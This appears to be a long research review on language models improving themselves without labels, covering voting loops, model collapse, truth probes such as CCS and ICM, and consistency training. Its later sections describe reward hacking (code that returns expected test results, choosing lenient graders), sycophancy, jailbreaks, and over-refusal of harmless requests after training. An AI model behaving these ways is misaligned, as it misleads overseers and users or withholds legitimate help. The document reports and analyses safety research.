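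Correct labels did not produce higher mathematics scores over a few rounds. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, R-Zero had a higher mathematics average than Absolute Zero for all four models, for example 49.9% against 46.4% on Qwen3-4B-Base. On general reasoning, Absolute Zero scored well above R-Zero for one of the Llama-based models (16.0% against 11.1%) and below or nearly level with it for the others. R-Zero trains on mathematics questions and Absolute Zero on code, so these scores reflect the subject of training as well as the quality of the labels.

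Checking answers exactly does not ensure that the questions are useful. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied proofs in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer verify every step. They argue that self-play still reaches a plateau because the question-writer learns to write artificially complicated problems that earn reward without helping the solver. When they had the model judge which problems would be useful, training continued for 200 rounds, and a 7-billion-parameter model eventually solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a coding task, where loops stalled if new data gave the solver nothing more to learn.

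### How long the gains last

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked in the fourth round and clearly declined from the ninth. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes DiagEvo, a loop that chooses questions by diagnosing the solver's weaknesses. DiagEvo's filter requires the most common answer to be well ahead of the second, but an error that most of the samples share can still pass it.

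| Loop with majority-vote labels | Rounds | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SeRL, Fang and colleagues | 6 | Levelled off after round 3 |
| R-Zero, Li and colleagues | 10 | Peaked in round 3, ended 11.6 points below the base model |
| R-Zero, Wang and colleagues | 15 | Peaked in round 4, then declined |
| DiagEvo, *Learning What to Practice* | 7 | Best mathematics average in round 5 |
| R-Quest, Li and colleagues | 10 | Best score in round 10 |

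The amount of training in a "round" varies between methods. R-Zero's solver takes 15 steps per round, so it peaks after about 45 to 60 steps, while SeRL takes about 470 smaller steps in a single round. The early peak therefore reflects R-Zero's design as much as self-written questions in general.

Some loops were still improving when their developers stopped. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains a model on images that the model renders with code, reports rising accuracy in its fifth round. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), pseudo-labels became more accurate over three rounds, whereas in R-Zero they became less accurate. But *Easy Samples* starts with some labelled data and uses an existing pool of unlabelled questions, so the questions can't drift as they do when the model writes them. Both runs are too short to rule out a later decline.

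Wang and colleagues looked for an early warning. Reward variance, the randomness of the output and two measures of variety all fluctuated without signalling the decline. They propose a different measure, for which they train a small language model on one round's questions and answers and then test how well it predicts the next round's text. If the next round is harder to predict, it contains something new. With a perfect fit, this *learnable information gain* equals

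KL(new round ‖ previous round) + entropy of new round − entropy of previous round.

In the 15-round run, the gain reached zero in round three, one round before accuracy peaked. The gain can be zero even when the questions have changed. If half of one round's questions are of type A and half are of type B, and the next round has only type A, the divergence is ln 2 and the entropy falls by ln 2, so the gain is zero. The measure also ignores correctness, so a round full of novel but faulty questions would score well.

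### The generation-verification gap

A loop needs some way to tell better answers from worse ones. Song and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, formalise this as the *generation-verification gap*:

gap = average quality of the answers the model selects − average quality of all its answers.

In the earlier example of self-grading, where 70% of the model's answers were right, the gap is 21 points for the grader that catches most of the mistakes and 2 points for the one that misses most of them. If there is no gap, the selected answers are no better than the rest, and imitating them does not improve the model.

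Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of models and found that, relative to the room left for improvement, it grew with the amount of computation used in pretraining. There was essentially no gap on factual questions, where a model that hasn't learned a fact usually can't recognise it either. More surprisingly, most models also showed no gap on small sudoku puzzles, even though checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. Only the largest models benefited from checking their own solutions. When the researchers repeated the process, the gains stopped within a few rounds.

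SeRL shows the same pattern with voting, where the model selects its most common answer. Single answers improved from round to round, but the accuracy of a 16-answer vote on MATH-500 did not keep rising, so single answers had less and less room to improve. Fang and colleagues regard the vote's accuracy as the upper limit for each round.

A gap of zero would explain a plateau but not a fall, which a negative gap might explain. In the cinema question with the special price for under-fives, a quarter of the answers are right but the vote selects a wrong one, so the gap is −25 points. The gap is also a looser limit than it appears, because it compares answers to the same questions. Wilson and colleagues found that training on some questions can correct majority answers to others.

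### Model collapse from generated data

Papers on these loops often cite *model collapse* as a reason the loops decline. The term comes from a different experiment, in which Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on data the previous one generated (*AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, 2024). Rare cases disappeared first, and the later models' output became narrower and less like the original data.

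This can happen without any reward or vote. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 is about a certain subject, and a model reproduces that frequency perfectly. A sample of 1,000 sentences from the model will leave out the subject 37% of the time. A model that learns only from such a sample can't relearn the subject. If every new model learns from 1,000 sentences generated by the previous model, the subject has a 73% chance of disappearing within five rounds.

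Vote-trained models also lose rare answers, but because the reward penalises them rather than by chance. These models can collapse even on a fixed set of questions written by people, and sampling more votes doesn't prevent it. A loop that writes its own questions could have both problems, and Huang and colleagues suggest model collapse as a possible cause of R-Zero's decline. But chance losses seem too slow to explain how quickly its questions became repetitive. Among 8,000 questions, a type with a 1% share appears about 80 times, and sampling would typically change that count by about nine per round. The question writer's reward more likely caused the rise from 17% to 69% in five rounds.

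The main reply to Shumailov and colleagues is that developers don't usually throw away their original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) tested both replacing the old data in each round and adding new data to it. In a simple regression model, the error from replacement grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With accumulation, it grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value. Accumulation also prevented the decline in their experiments with language models.

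That result counters the claim that collapse is inevitable, but generated data can still do harm. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) showed that even a small fixed share of generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that researchers use "model collapse" for several different outcomes, which accounts for part of the disagreement. For example, a model can lose rare cases while its average error stays bounded, or stop improving without getting worse.

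When a model writes its own questions, keeping real data means keeping real questions in the loop. SeRL keeps its 500 original problems, and *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds human-written examples to R-Zero. This may keep the questions varied and well posed, but it doesn't correct the labels if the answers still come from a vote.

### Research loops in AI laboratories

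AI systems also help with the research that produces their successors. Anthropic and, separately, Cunningham and colleagues published reports in September 2026 on AI speeding up AI research. In this kind of loop, a model might propose a change to a training method, write the code and run the experiment. The code can crash, or the new method can do worse than the old one on a test, even if the model gave it a high chance of success. Because these results check the model's judgment, faster research of this kind is not evidence that training on self-agreement works. Anthropic's own models supply the ratings for its index of how far it has automated its research, so the index lacks this check.

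## Choosing labels because they fit together

Majority voting compares several answers to the same question. A model can also agree or disagree with itself across different questions, and some researchers use this to label a whole set of questions at once. In the cinema example, "the total is £42" and "the total is £40" can't both be true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about at least one of them. *Label coherence* is how well a set of labels fits together according to the model, measured, for example, by how well the model can predict each label from the others. Researchers can maximise it without an answer key, but wrong labels can also fit together.

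### Statements and their negations

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for this kind of agreement inside the model. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), trains a *probe*, a small formula that turns the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) into a probability that the text is true. CCS doesn't change the model or use its written answers.

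Each yes-or-no question becomes two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The probe gives the first a probability p₊ and the second a probability p₋. Training minimises the average over all questions of

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises uncertain answers. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25; 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.05; and 1 and 0 give zero. Burns and colleagues also subtract the average activation of the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement's activation, and do the same for "No". Without this step, the probe could just detect whether the last word is "Yes" or "No".

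A probe that gives 1 to every true statement and 0 to every false one has the same loss as a probe that does the reverse, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both interpretations against the test labels and reported the better result, although they also describe a way to choose between them that, in principle, needs no labels.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own adjusted answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on true labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

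### Other features with the same structure

Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a language model other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any way of dividing the questions into two groups can satisfy the loss. For example, a probe could divide film reviews by whether they have an even number of words. For even reviews, it would give 1 to "positive" and 0 to "negative", and for odd reviews it would do the opposite. Every pair would sum to 1 and every answer would be confident, so the loss would be zero, even though the probe's answers wouldn't depend on whether the reviewer liked the film.

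A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any probe and any other way of sorting the questions, there is a probe that sorts them that way and has the same loss, under a slightly corrected version of the loss. Neither theorem shows that training would find such a probe, or that it could be as simple as the one in CCS. But the theorems remove the reason to expect the loss itself to single out truth, so what the probe learns depends on which feature is easiest to find.

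Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding features to the text. They ended each film review with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, and trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. (Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.)

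Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, without using consistency. The two methods gave similar predictions, and in an earlier analysis they cite, PCA was 97–98% as effective as CCS. This suggests that CCS succeeds mostly because truth is prominent in the activations for those datasets, and that the consistency requirement adds little.

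### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, respond to this problem by asking for more than consistency between a statement and its negation. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. It works on claims that are true or false, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B". The score for a set of labels D is

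U(D) = α × Σ ln P(label i | claim i, all the other labelled claims) − contradictions,

where P is the probability that the model assigns to a label after reading the other labelled claims in its prompt. The constant α, usually between 20 and 50, sets how much predictability counts against contradictions. The rules for contradictions are simple: two different answers to a question can't both be right, and A and B can't each be better than the other.

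Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, which may be new or already in the set, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable given all the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries each consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keeps the pair with the higher score.
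4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it keeps the change with probability exp(change in score / temperature).
5. It lowers the temperature and returns to step 2.

Early in the search, the fourth step lets ICM escape from a poor set of labels. At the starting temperature of 10, ICM keeps a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time, compared with less than 1% at a temperature of 1. When the search ends, developers fine-tune the model on the labels or place them in its prompt as examples.

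Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. They give no numbers, so the probabilities in the table are invented. The formula counts each contradiction twice, once in each order, and α is 50.

| Claims labelled true | Probability of each label, given the other three | Predictability (sum of logarithms) | Contradictions | Score |
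|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| Lying and cheating are more harmless | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102 |
| One of each | 0.20 | −6.44 | 0 | −322 |
| All four | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

Marking everything true scores highest because a column of identical labels is very easy to predict and the penalty for contradictions is small. ICM therefore repairs contradictions directly in its third step, since Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone still left many. Once the repairs exclude the last row, the row that favours honesty and correct code comes first. But the second row contains no contradictions either. It ranks below the first only because of the model's own probabilities, and a model trained mostly on text that praised lying could rank the two the other way.

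### Results against human labels

The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models after fine-tuning on different labels, and of CCS probes. The tasks were to judge whether solutions to GSM8K problems were correct, whether answers to TruthfulQA questions were correct, which response to a request was better (Alpaca), and which of two blog posts a man had written. The GPT-4o labels are majority votes of ten.

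| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 (one person per label) | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Blog authors | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 | – |

On three tasks, ICM came within about a point of training on the true labels. On Alpaca it did better than training on human labels, but each human training label came from a single crowdworker, while the test labels were majority votes of four people. The blog task was meant to represent work at which models outperform people. The human annotators were right about 60% of the time, so their judgements would have been poor training labels.

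Wen and colleagues thought the results were too good to be true, so they reran the method on files that contained no labels, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code on a different model. They can't rule out that the public test questions were in Llama's pretraining data. They cite an experiment on private data as evidence against this explanation. Claude 4 Sonnet's base model labelled 5,000 pairs of responses, and they used these labels to train a reward model, which they then used to train an assistant. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, so the comparison depends partly on one Claude model's scoring of another.

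Removing ICM's contradiction rules made little difference on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search then nearly always gave every claim the same label. Starting from eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately. Unlike CCS, which can't tell truth from its opposite, ICM asks the model to predict the words "True" and "False", whose meanings it has already learned. This probably helps the search recover from a bad start.

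The ICM labels also worked better than true labels that the researchers had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because the ICM labels match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM mainly teaches a model to apply a concept it already has. Two months before the ICM paper, Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025) introduced *joint inference* in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*. This method also adapts a model to a task without labels, and their university, EPFL, reports that it often matches supervised methods.

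Later work supports this interpretation. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that training on ICM's labels no longer matched training on true labels when the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to 30,000. Accuracy rose more with true labels, probably because a larger training run can teach a model something new. They also tried *bootstrapped few-shot prompting*, which needs much less compute. The model labels the examples several times, each time with its previous labels in the prompt. The resulting labels were often about as accurate as those from ICM.

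### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one task that ICM should fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. The model was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing.

The failure is unsurprising, because no method could have guessed this preference from the instruction. But the correct labels were coherent in the ordinary sense, since they follow a very simple rule and a reader who noticed it could predict each label from the others. ICM still did not find them because its search begins with random labels and relies on the model's existing idea of a good poem to improve them, and that idea doesn't involve the sun. Anthropic also says the method is limited in practice because it needs many examples in one prompt, so it doesn't work with long inputs.

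### Three challenges for label-free methods

In the poem task, the wanted concept was obscure. A more dangerous case is when the wanted concept is familiar but another one is more prominent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built tests for this and two other conditions that standard benchmarks lack. They tested CCS, PCA and several kinds of prompting on Llama models. They also tested *easy-to-hard* training, which trains a probe on labelled easy questions (here, which of two numbers is larger) and applies it to harder ones. They used bootstrapped few-shot prompting in place of ICM, so their results are indirect evidence about ICM.

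The first challenge is that features other than truth can be prominent to the model. Each GSM8K problem came with one right and one wrong solution, and the researchers added a cue to one at random. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given that solution's answer, which invites *sycophancy*, the tendency to side with an opinion in the prompt. This cue lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. None of the three cues indicated the right answer, so the differences in accuracy probably came from how prominent each cue was to the model.

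Changing the instruction did not solve the problem. When the researchers asked which political statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When they asked which online comments were sexually explicit, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception on the comments, but its labels for the political statements still matched leaning better than accuracy.

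The second challenge is an unbalanced training set. Someone looking for malicious code, for example, will usually have a collection that is almost entirely harmless. CCS is vulnerable to this because it subtracts the average activation for each answer. If every claim in the training set is true, every statement ending in "Yes" is true and every one ending in "No" is false, so removing the effect of the last word should also remove the effect of truth. As expected, CCS and PCA did worse on GSM8K when all the training solutions were correct. But they did as well as usual, or better, when all the solutions were wrong, which Canavan and colleagues could not explain.

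The researchers then used sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75. Easy-to-hard training, which doesn't use those sequences, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

The third challenge is questions with no definite answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as views on gun law. A good method would give extreme scores to right and wrong solutions and middling scores to opinions. On their scale, a method gets 100% if all the variation in its scores comes from the mathematics, and 50% if it spreads its scores in the same way on both. No label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. The mixture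 is artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, and some methods learned to separate the two sources.

### Two hopes

Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. One combined label-free and easy-to-hard training, in the hope that the easy labelled questions would exclude irrelevant features. For example, they trained a probe jointly on the CCS loss for the hard questions and on true labels for the easy ones. The other combined up to 256 probes, in the hope that at least some would follow the truth. They weighted each probe by either its agreement with the others or its accuracy on the easy questions.

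Both remedies helped in some cases, but neither was reliable across the three challenges. Combinations of PCA probes were the only methods that did not favour political leaning when the researchers asked for factual correctness. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed an earlier repair for CCS, which normalises the activations of each cluster of similar examples separately, but this did not appreciably improve accuracy when the prompt cited a professor.

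Canavan and colleagues warn that failures like these could go unnoticed without true labels, for example when a developer uses such a method to detect illegal behaviour that people would miss.

### A theory of coherence

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a mathematical account of why label-free methods work. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on as

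χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …,

where each probability comes from the model and depends on the answers before it. The sum is the logarithm of the probability of all the answers together. Without its minus sign, it is also the number of bits needed to write the answers down using the model as a code, so coherent answers are ones that the model can compress. The definition requires that the order of the questions make no difference. That is true of an ideal Bayesian reasoner but only roughly true of a language model.

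In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. The other 70% put mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on chips, split evenly among the four combinations. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers (35% to 30%), and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on chips. Answering each question separately would therefore miss the most coherent pair of answers, which is mayonnaise on both. Its coherence is log₂ 0.3, or −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

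Qiu and colleagues find coherent answers by repeatedly picking a question and sampling a new answer to it, given the current answers to the others. They show that this procedure includes debates in which two copies of a model keep revising their arguments in reply to each other. ICM is a closely related method that predicts each label from all the others, whereas coherence uses only the earlier ones.

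Their first main theorem needs some labelled questions. If N of the questions have known answers, then with probability 1 − δ the accuracy of any set of answers on all the questions differs from its accuracy on the labelled ones by at most

√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

With 1,000 labelled questions and δ at 0.05, the limit is 11 percentage points for answers that take 10 bits to describe and 32 points for answers that take 100. Coherence therefore makes a test on labelled questions more informative, but it doesn't make the answers right. If a very coherent set of answers is right on 30% of the labelled questions, the theorem implies that it is also wrong on most of the others.

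A second theorem concerns the choice of model for measuring coherence, which Qiu and colleagues call the *prior*. It gives a lower limit on accuracy that is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. They conclude that a pretrained language model is the best prior available in practice. The theorem applies only to extremely unlikely outcomes, because log₂(1/δ) must be much larger than the number of bits in the answers. For answers of 100 bits, δ must be far smaller than 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If log₂(1/δ) is 1,000, the lower limit is above zero only with more than 1,500 labelled questions. Qiu and colleagues caution that raising a lower limit doesn't make a method the best in practice, and they have not compared their method with others.

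Methods such as ICM use no labelled questions for the task, so neither theorem covers them directly. Qiu and colleagues suggest that pretraining has already supplied the labels. They conjecture that maximising coherence under a pretrained model is equivalent to using labels and coherence together, provided the number of unlabelled questions is suitable. They give an informal argument for this but do not claim to have proved it.

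They also consider the objection that a conspiracy theory can be coherent, and answer that pretraining data makes most such theories improbable. They leave open whether this is enough to identify a single best set of beliefs. They add that a developer who wants readable answers, or answers with particular values, could use a different prior. This works because the procedure maximises agreement with whatever model measures the coherence, so it favours truth only to the extent that the model already does.

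Their experiments are small. In one, a 0.6-billion-parameter model gave higher probabilities to deliberately misleading solutions by GPT-5 than to honest ones when it processed each solution separately. The honest solutions scored higher when the researchers measured how much related solutions raised one another's probabilities. But GPT-5 was asked to write the misleading solutions, and a model's genuine mistakes may fit together better.

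In another experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model answered sets of 100 GSM8K problems, with its own earlier answers as examples. In the best setting, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%. That round usually came about halfway through, but identifying it requires the correct answers. When the model relied only on its latest answers, some runs collapsed, so the researchers generated half of the new answers with the original prompt. Storing the original model's votes similarly stabilised the majority-vote runs by Shafayat and colleagues.

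### Choosing between coherent sets

Several sets of labels can fit together equally well. Suppose that, in the sauce example, 29% of people put mayonnaise on both foods, 1% put anchovy paste on both, and nobody uses either sauce on only one. Each answer then predicts the other with certainty, so mayonnaise twice and anchovy paste twice both get the highest possible predictability score in ICM. The measure that Qiu and colleagues use scores mayonnaise twice higher (−1.8 against −6.6), but only because mayonnaise is more common. For factual questions, this would mean preferring the belief that is more familiar to the model.

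When a model makes the same mistake on every question, such as overlooking special prices like the one for under-fives, its labels are especially likely to be coherent. ICM can correct a mistake on one question if the label clashes with those on similar questions, but here all the wrong labels follow the same rule and predict one another, so their agreement adds no evidence that they are correct. A rule against accepting both £40 and £42 doesn't help, because the model consistently accepts £42.

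Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, suggested that a model would contain only a few features that resemble truth, so people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because a model must represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people to predict internet text, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

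The number of candidate label sets may matter less than where they differ from the truth. If 1,000 wrong candidates each disagree with the truth on half the questions, 20 randomly chosen questions with reliable answers will rule out all of them at least 99.9% of the time. But a set of labels that reproduces what well-informed people believe would pass every check those people could make, including on questions where they are wrong. Shrivastava and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt that simple label-free methods will draw superhuman knowledge out of very capable models.

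## How consistency training changes undesirable behaviour

Developers also use self-consistency to change how a model treats its users. For example, a model's answer to a question shouldn't change when the user hints at a preferred answer. Training the model to answer the same way with and without the hint should make it harder to flatter or manipulate. This is a form of *consistency training*, which means training a model's outputs to agree across samples, wordings or formats without an answer key. It has worked well on models that already behave well without pressure, but on models that misbehave even then, it has made some faults rarer and others more common.

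### Answering alike with and without a hint

*Position* describes a model that agrees with a user who calls the flavouring MSG harmful, and also agrees with a user who calls it safe. Either reply could pass unnoticed on its own, but together they reveal sycophancy, which also misled label-search methods when a prompt cited a professor. A developer can spot the sycophancy without knowing whether MSG is harmful, but standard training scores each reply separately, so it can't penalise the contradiction.

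Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, turned this idea into a training method, known as BCT. The model first answers a plain question. A program then adds a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B, and fine-tuning minimises

−ln π(answer to the plain question | question with the hint),

where π is the policy. This makes the original answer, including its reasoning, more probable when the hint is present.

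The correct answer to the cinema question, which includes a special price for under-fives, is 40. Suppose a model answers 40 to the plain question but switches to 42 when the user suggests 42. BCT trains it to keep answering 40. But if the model overlooks the special price and answers 42 to the plain question, BCT trains it to keep answering 42, even when the user correctly suggests 40.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo with hints that pointed to a random option, then measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed to that answer. On new kinds of questions, this difference fell from 23 percentage points to 3. Training on the model's own answers to questions without hints lowered it only to 16.

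The training also reduced the average effect of eight other influences that it hadn't included, from 43 points to 27, compared with 38 for training without hints. The results varied widely. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the model changed a correct answer 17% of the time, down from 50%. A written argument for a wrong answer still swayed it almost as much as before (59 points, down from 67). When it judged which of two responses was better, swapping their order changed its verdict about as often as before. Chua and colleagues point out that BCT can't target this problem directly, because there is no way to present two options without an order. The model's answers also became no more consistent across rewordings of the same question.

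### Matching activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method that works on the model's activations, *activation consistency training* (ACT). It minimises the average, over all layers and over the tokens that end both prompts, of

‖activations with the hint − activations without it‖².

The activations for the prompt without the hint come from the original model and stay fixed. In a preliminary test on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the researchers copied these activations directly into the model while it processed the hinted prompt. This raised the rate at which it resisted wrong suggestions from 49% to 86%. Training with ACT raised the rate only to 64%.

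They also applied both methods to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts worded to get a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse, for example by presenting the request as role-play. The table shows results for two larger models, with separate training runs for sycophancy and jailbreaks. The harmless requests in the last column resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Training | Resisted a wrong suggestion | Answered harmful requests in jailbreaks | Answered harmless requests |
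|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 67.8% | 76.4% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BCT | 79.5% | 11.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ACT | 80.1% | 56.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 86.0% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BCT | 89.2% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ACT | 86.7% | 52.2% | 95.2% |

The two methods did about equally well against sycophancy, but BCT was much better against jailbreaks. BCT also made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data, as developers commonly do, would reduce this problem.

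For the jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when someone added a jailbreak. This filter required a judgement about which responses were safe, so the training used some outside information. They warn that the same method could make a model consistently unsafe if it doesn't already behave well on plain prompts.

### Models trained to misbehave

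In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested that possibility at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They trained copies of seven open models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, to misbehave in one of four ways, producing 108 faulty models.

- *Reward hacking* means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. A model might write code that returns the expected test results without solving the problem, or choose the most lenient grader.
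- *Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. These models learned from risky financial advice, and then answered unrelated questions such as what they would do as ruler of the world.
- *Sycophancy* in this study meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors. The training examples showed only users who were right, but the models learned to confirm wrong answers too.
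- *Spurious correlation* means relying on a clue that merely happened to accompany the right answer. In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned "ambiance" were positive. In the test, Africa and Mani reversed the pattern.

After this preparation, the average rate of misbehaviour was 78% for sycophancy, 76% for reward hacking, 40% for spurious correlation and 18% for emergent misalignment. The researchers then tested seven kinds of consistency training, starting from the faulty model each time, and measured the rate again after each.

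| Method | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The answer with the highest average log-probability out of three |
| Diverse decoding | The best of three answers produced by different decoding methods, as judged by a separate ranking model |
| Multi-view consistency | Answers that keep the same meaning in at least one other format, as judged by GPT-4o mini |
| Self-refinement | The model's revision of its own draft |
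| Self-rewarding | One answer with the model's own grade attached |
| BCT | The model's output for a plain prompt, paired with a prompt that encourages misbehaviour |
| ACT | The activations for the plain prompt, with the same pairs |

The study tests whether making a model consistent can strengthen a fault, but not how hundreds of steps of majority voting would affect that fault. None of its methods uses the majority-vote reward, and most generate their training answers once, whereas majority voting collects new votes at every step. Its version of self-rewarding is also much simpler than the repeated self-grading loops.

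### Which faults became rarer

| Behaviour | Runs | Runs in which it became less common |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 175 | 63% |
| Spurious correlation | 173 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 25% |

Without any systematic effect, each figure would be close to 50%. Reward hacking and emergent misalignment therefore tended to decline, spurious correlation showed no trend, and sycophancy usually failed to decline. (Africa and Mani give the total as 602 runs, but these rows add up to 682. The lower total seems to count only 80 of the 160 BCT and ACT runs.)

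Much of the result for reward hacking comes from BCT and ACT, which reduced it in 39 of 40 runs. The other five methods reduced it in 53% of runs, which is close to chance. Those five methods reduced emergent misalignment in 64% of runs and sycophancy in 25%, so the sycophancy result doesn't depend on BCT and ACT.

These percentages show the direction of each change but not its size. Across the five other methods, in models of up to 20 billion parameters, reward hacking fell by an average of 9.1 percentage points and emergent misalignment by 1.8, while sycophancy rose by 4.2. Individual runs differed by much more than these averages.

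### Stable and erratic habits

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training reinforces a bad habit that is stable across samples and wordings, and weakens one that varies. This applies the usual argument for trusting a majority to behaviour: mistakes tend to be spread over many different responses. Suppose a model cheats on 60% of its attempts at a task, in six equally common ways, and does the task properly on the other 40%. Each way of cheating accounts for only 10% of the attempts, so doing the task properly is the most common response, and reinforcing it reduces cheating. But if 60% of another model's responses tell users they are right, always in the same words, the same training would reinforce the flattery.

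When an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave training answers to the same prompts, the KL divergence between their answers was about ten times larger for reward hacking than for sycophancy. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, whereas attempts at reward hacking varied greatly.

The explanation is plausible, but this evidence for it is indirect because it shows how much two models differ, while the proposed cause is how much one model's answers vary. The tasks may also account for some of the difference, since the sycophancy problems were all the same kind of arithmetic and the reward-hacking tasks came from six categories. Africa and Mani did not report this comparison for the other two faults. They also define emergent misalignment as coherent, yet it declined as an erratic behaviour would.

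### How much depends on selection

A consistency method can also strengthen a fault by choosing bad answers over good ones. Africa and Mani state when this happens for methods that sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Let

η(s) = probability that an answer with score s is misaligned.

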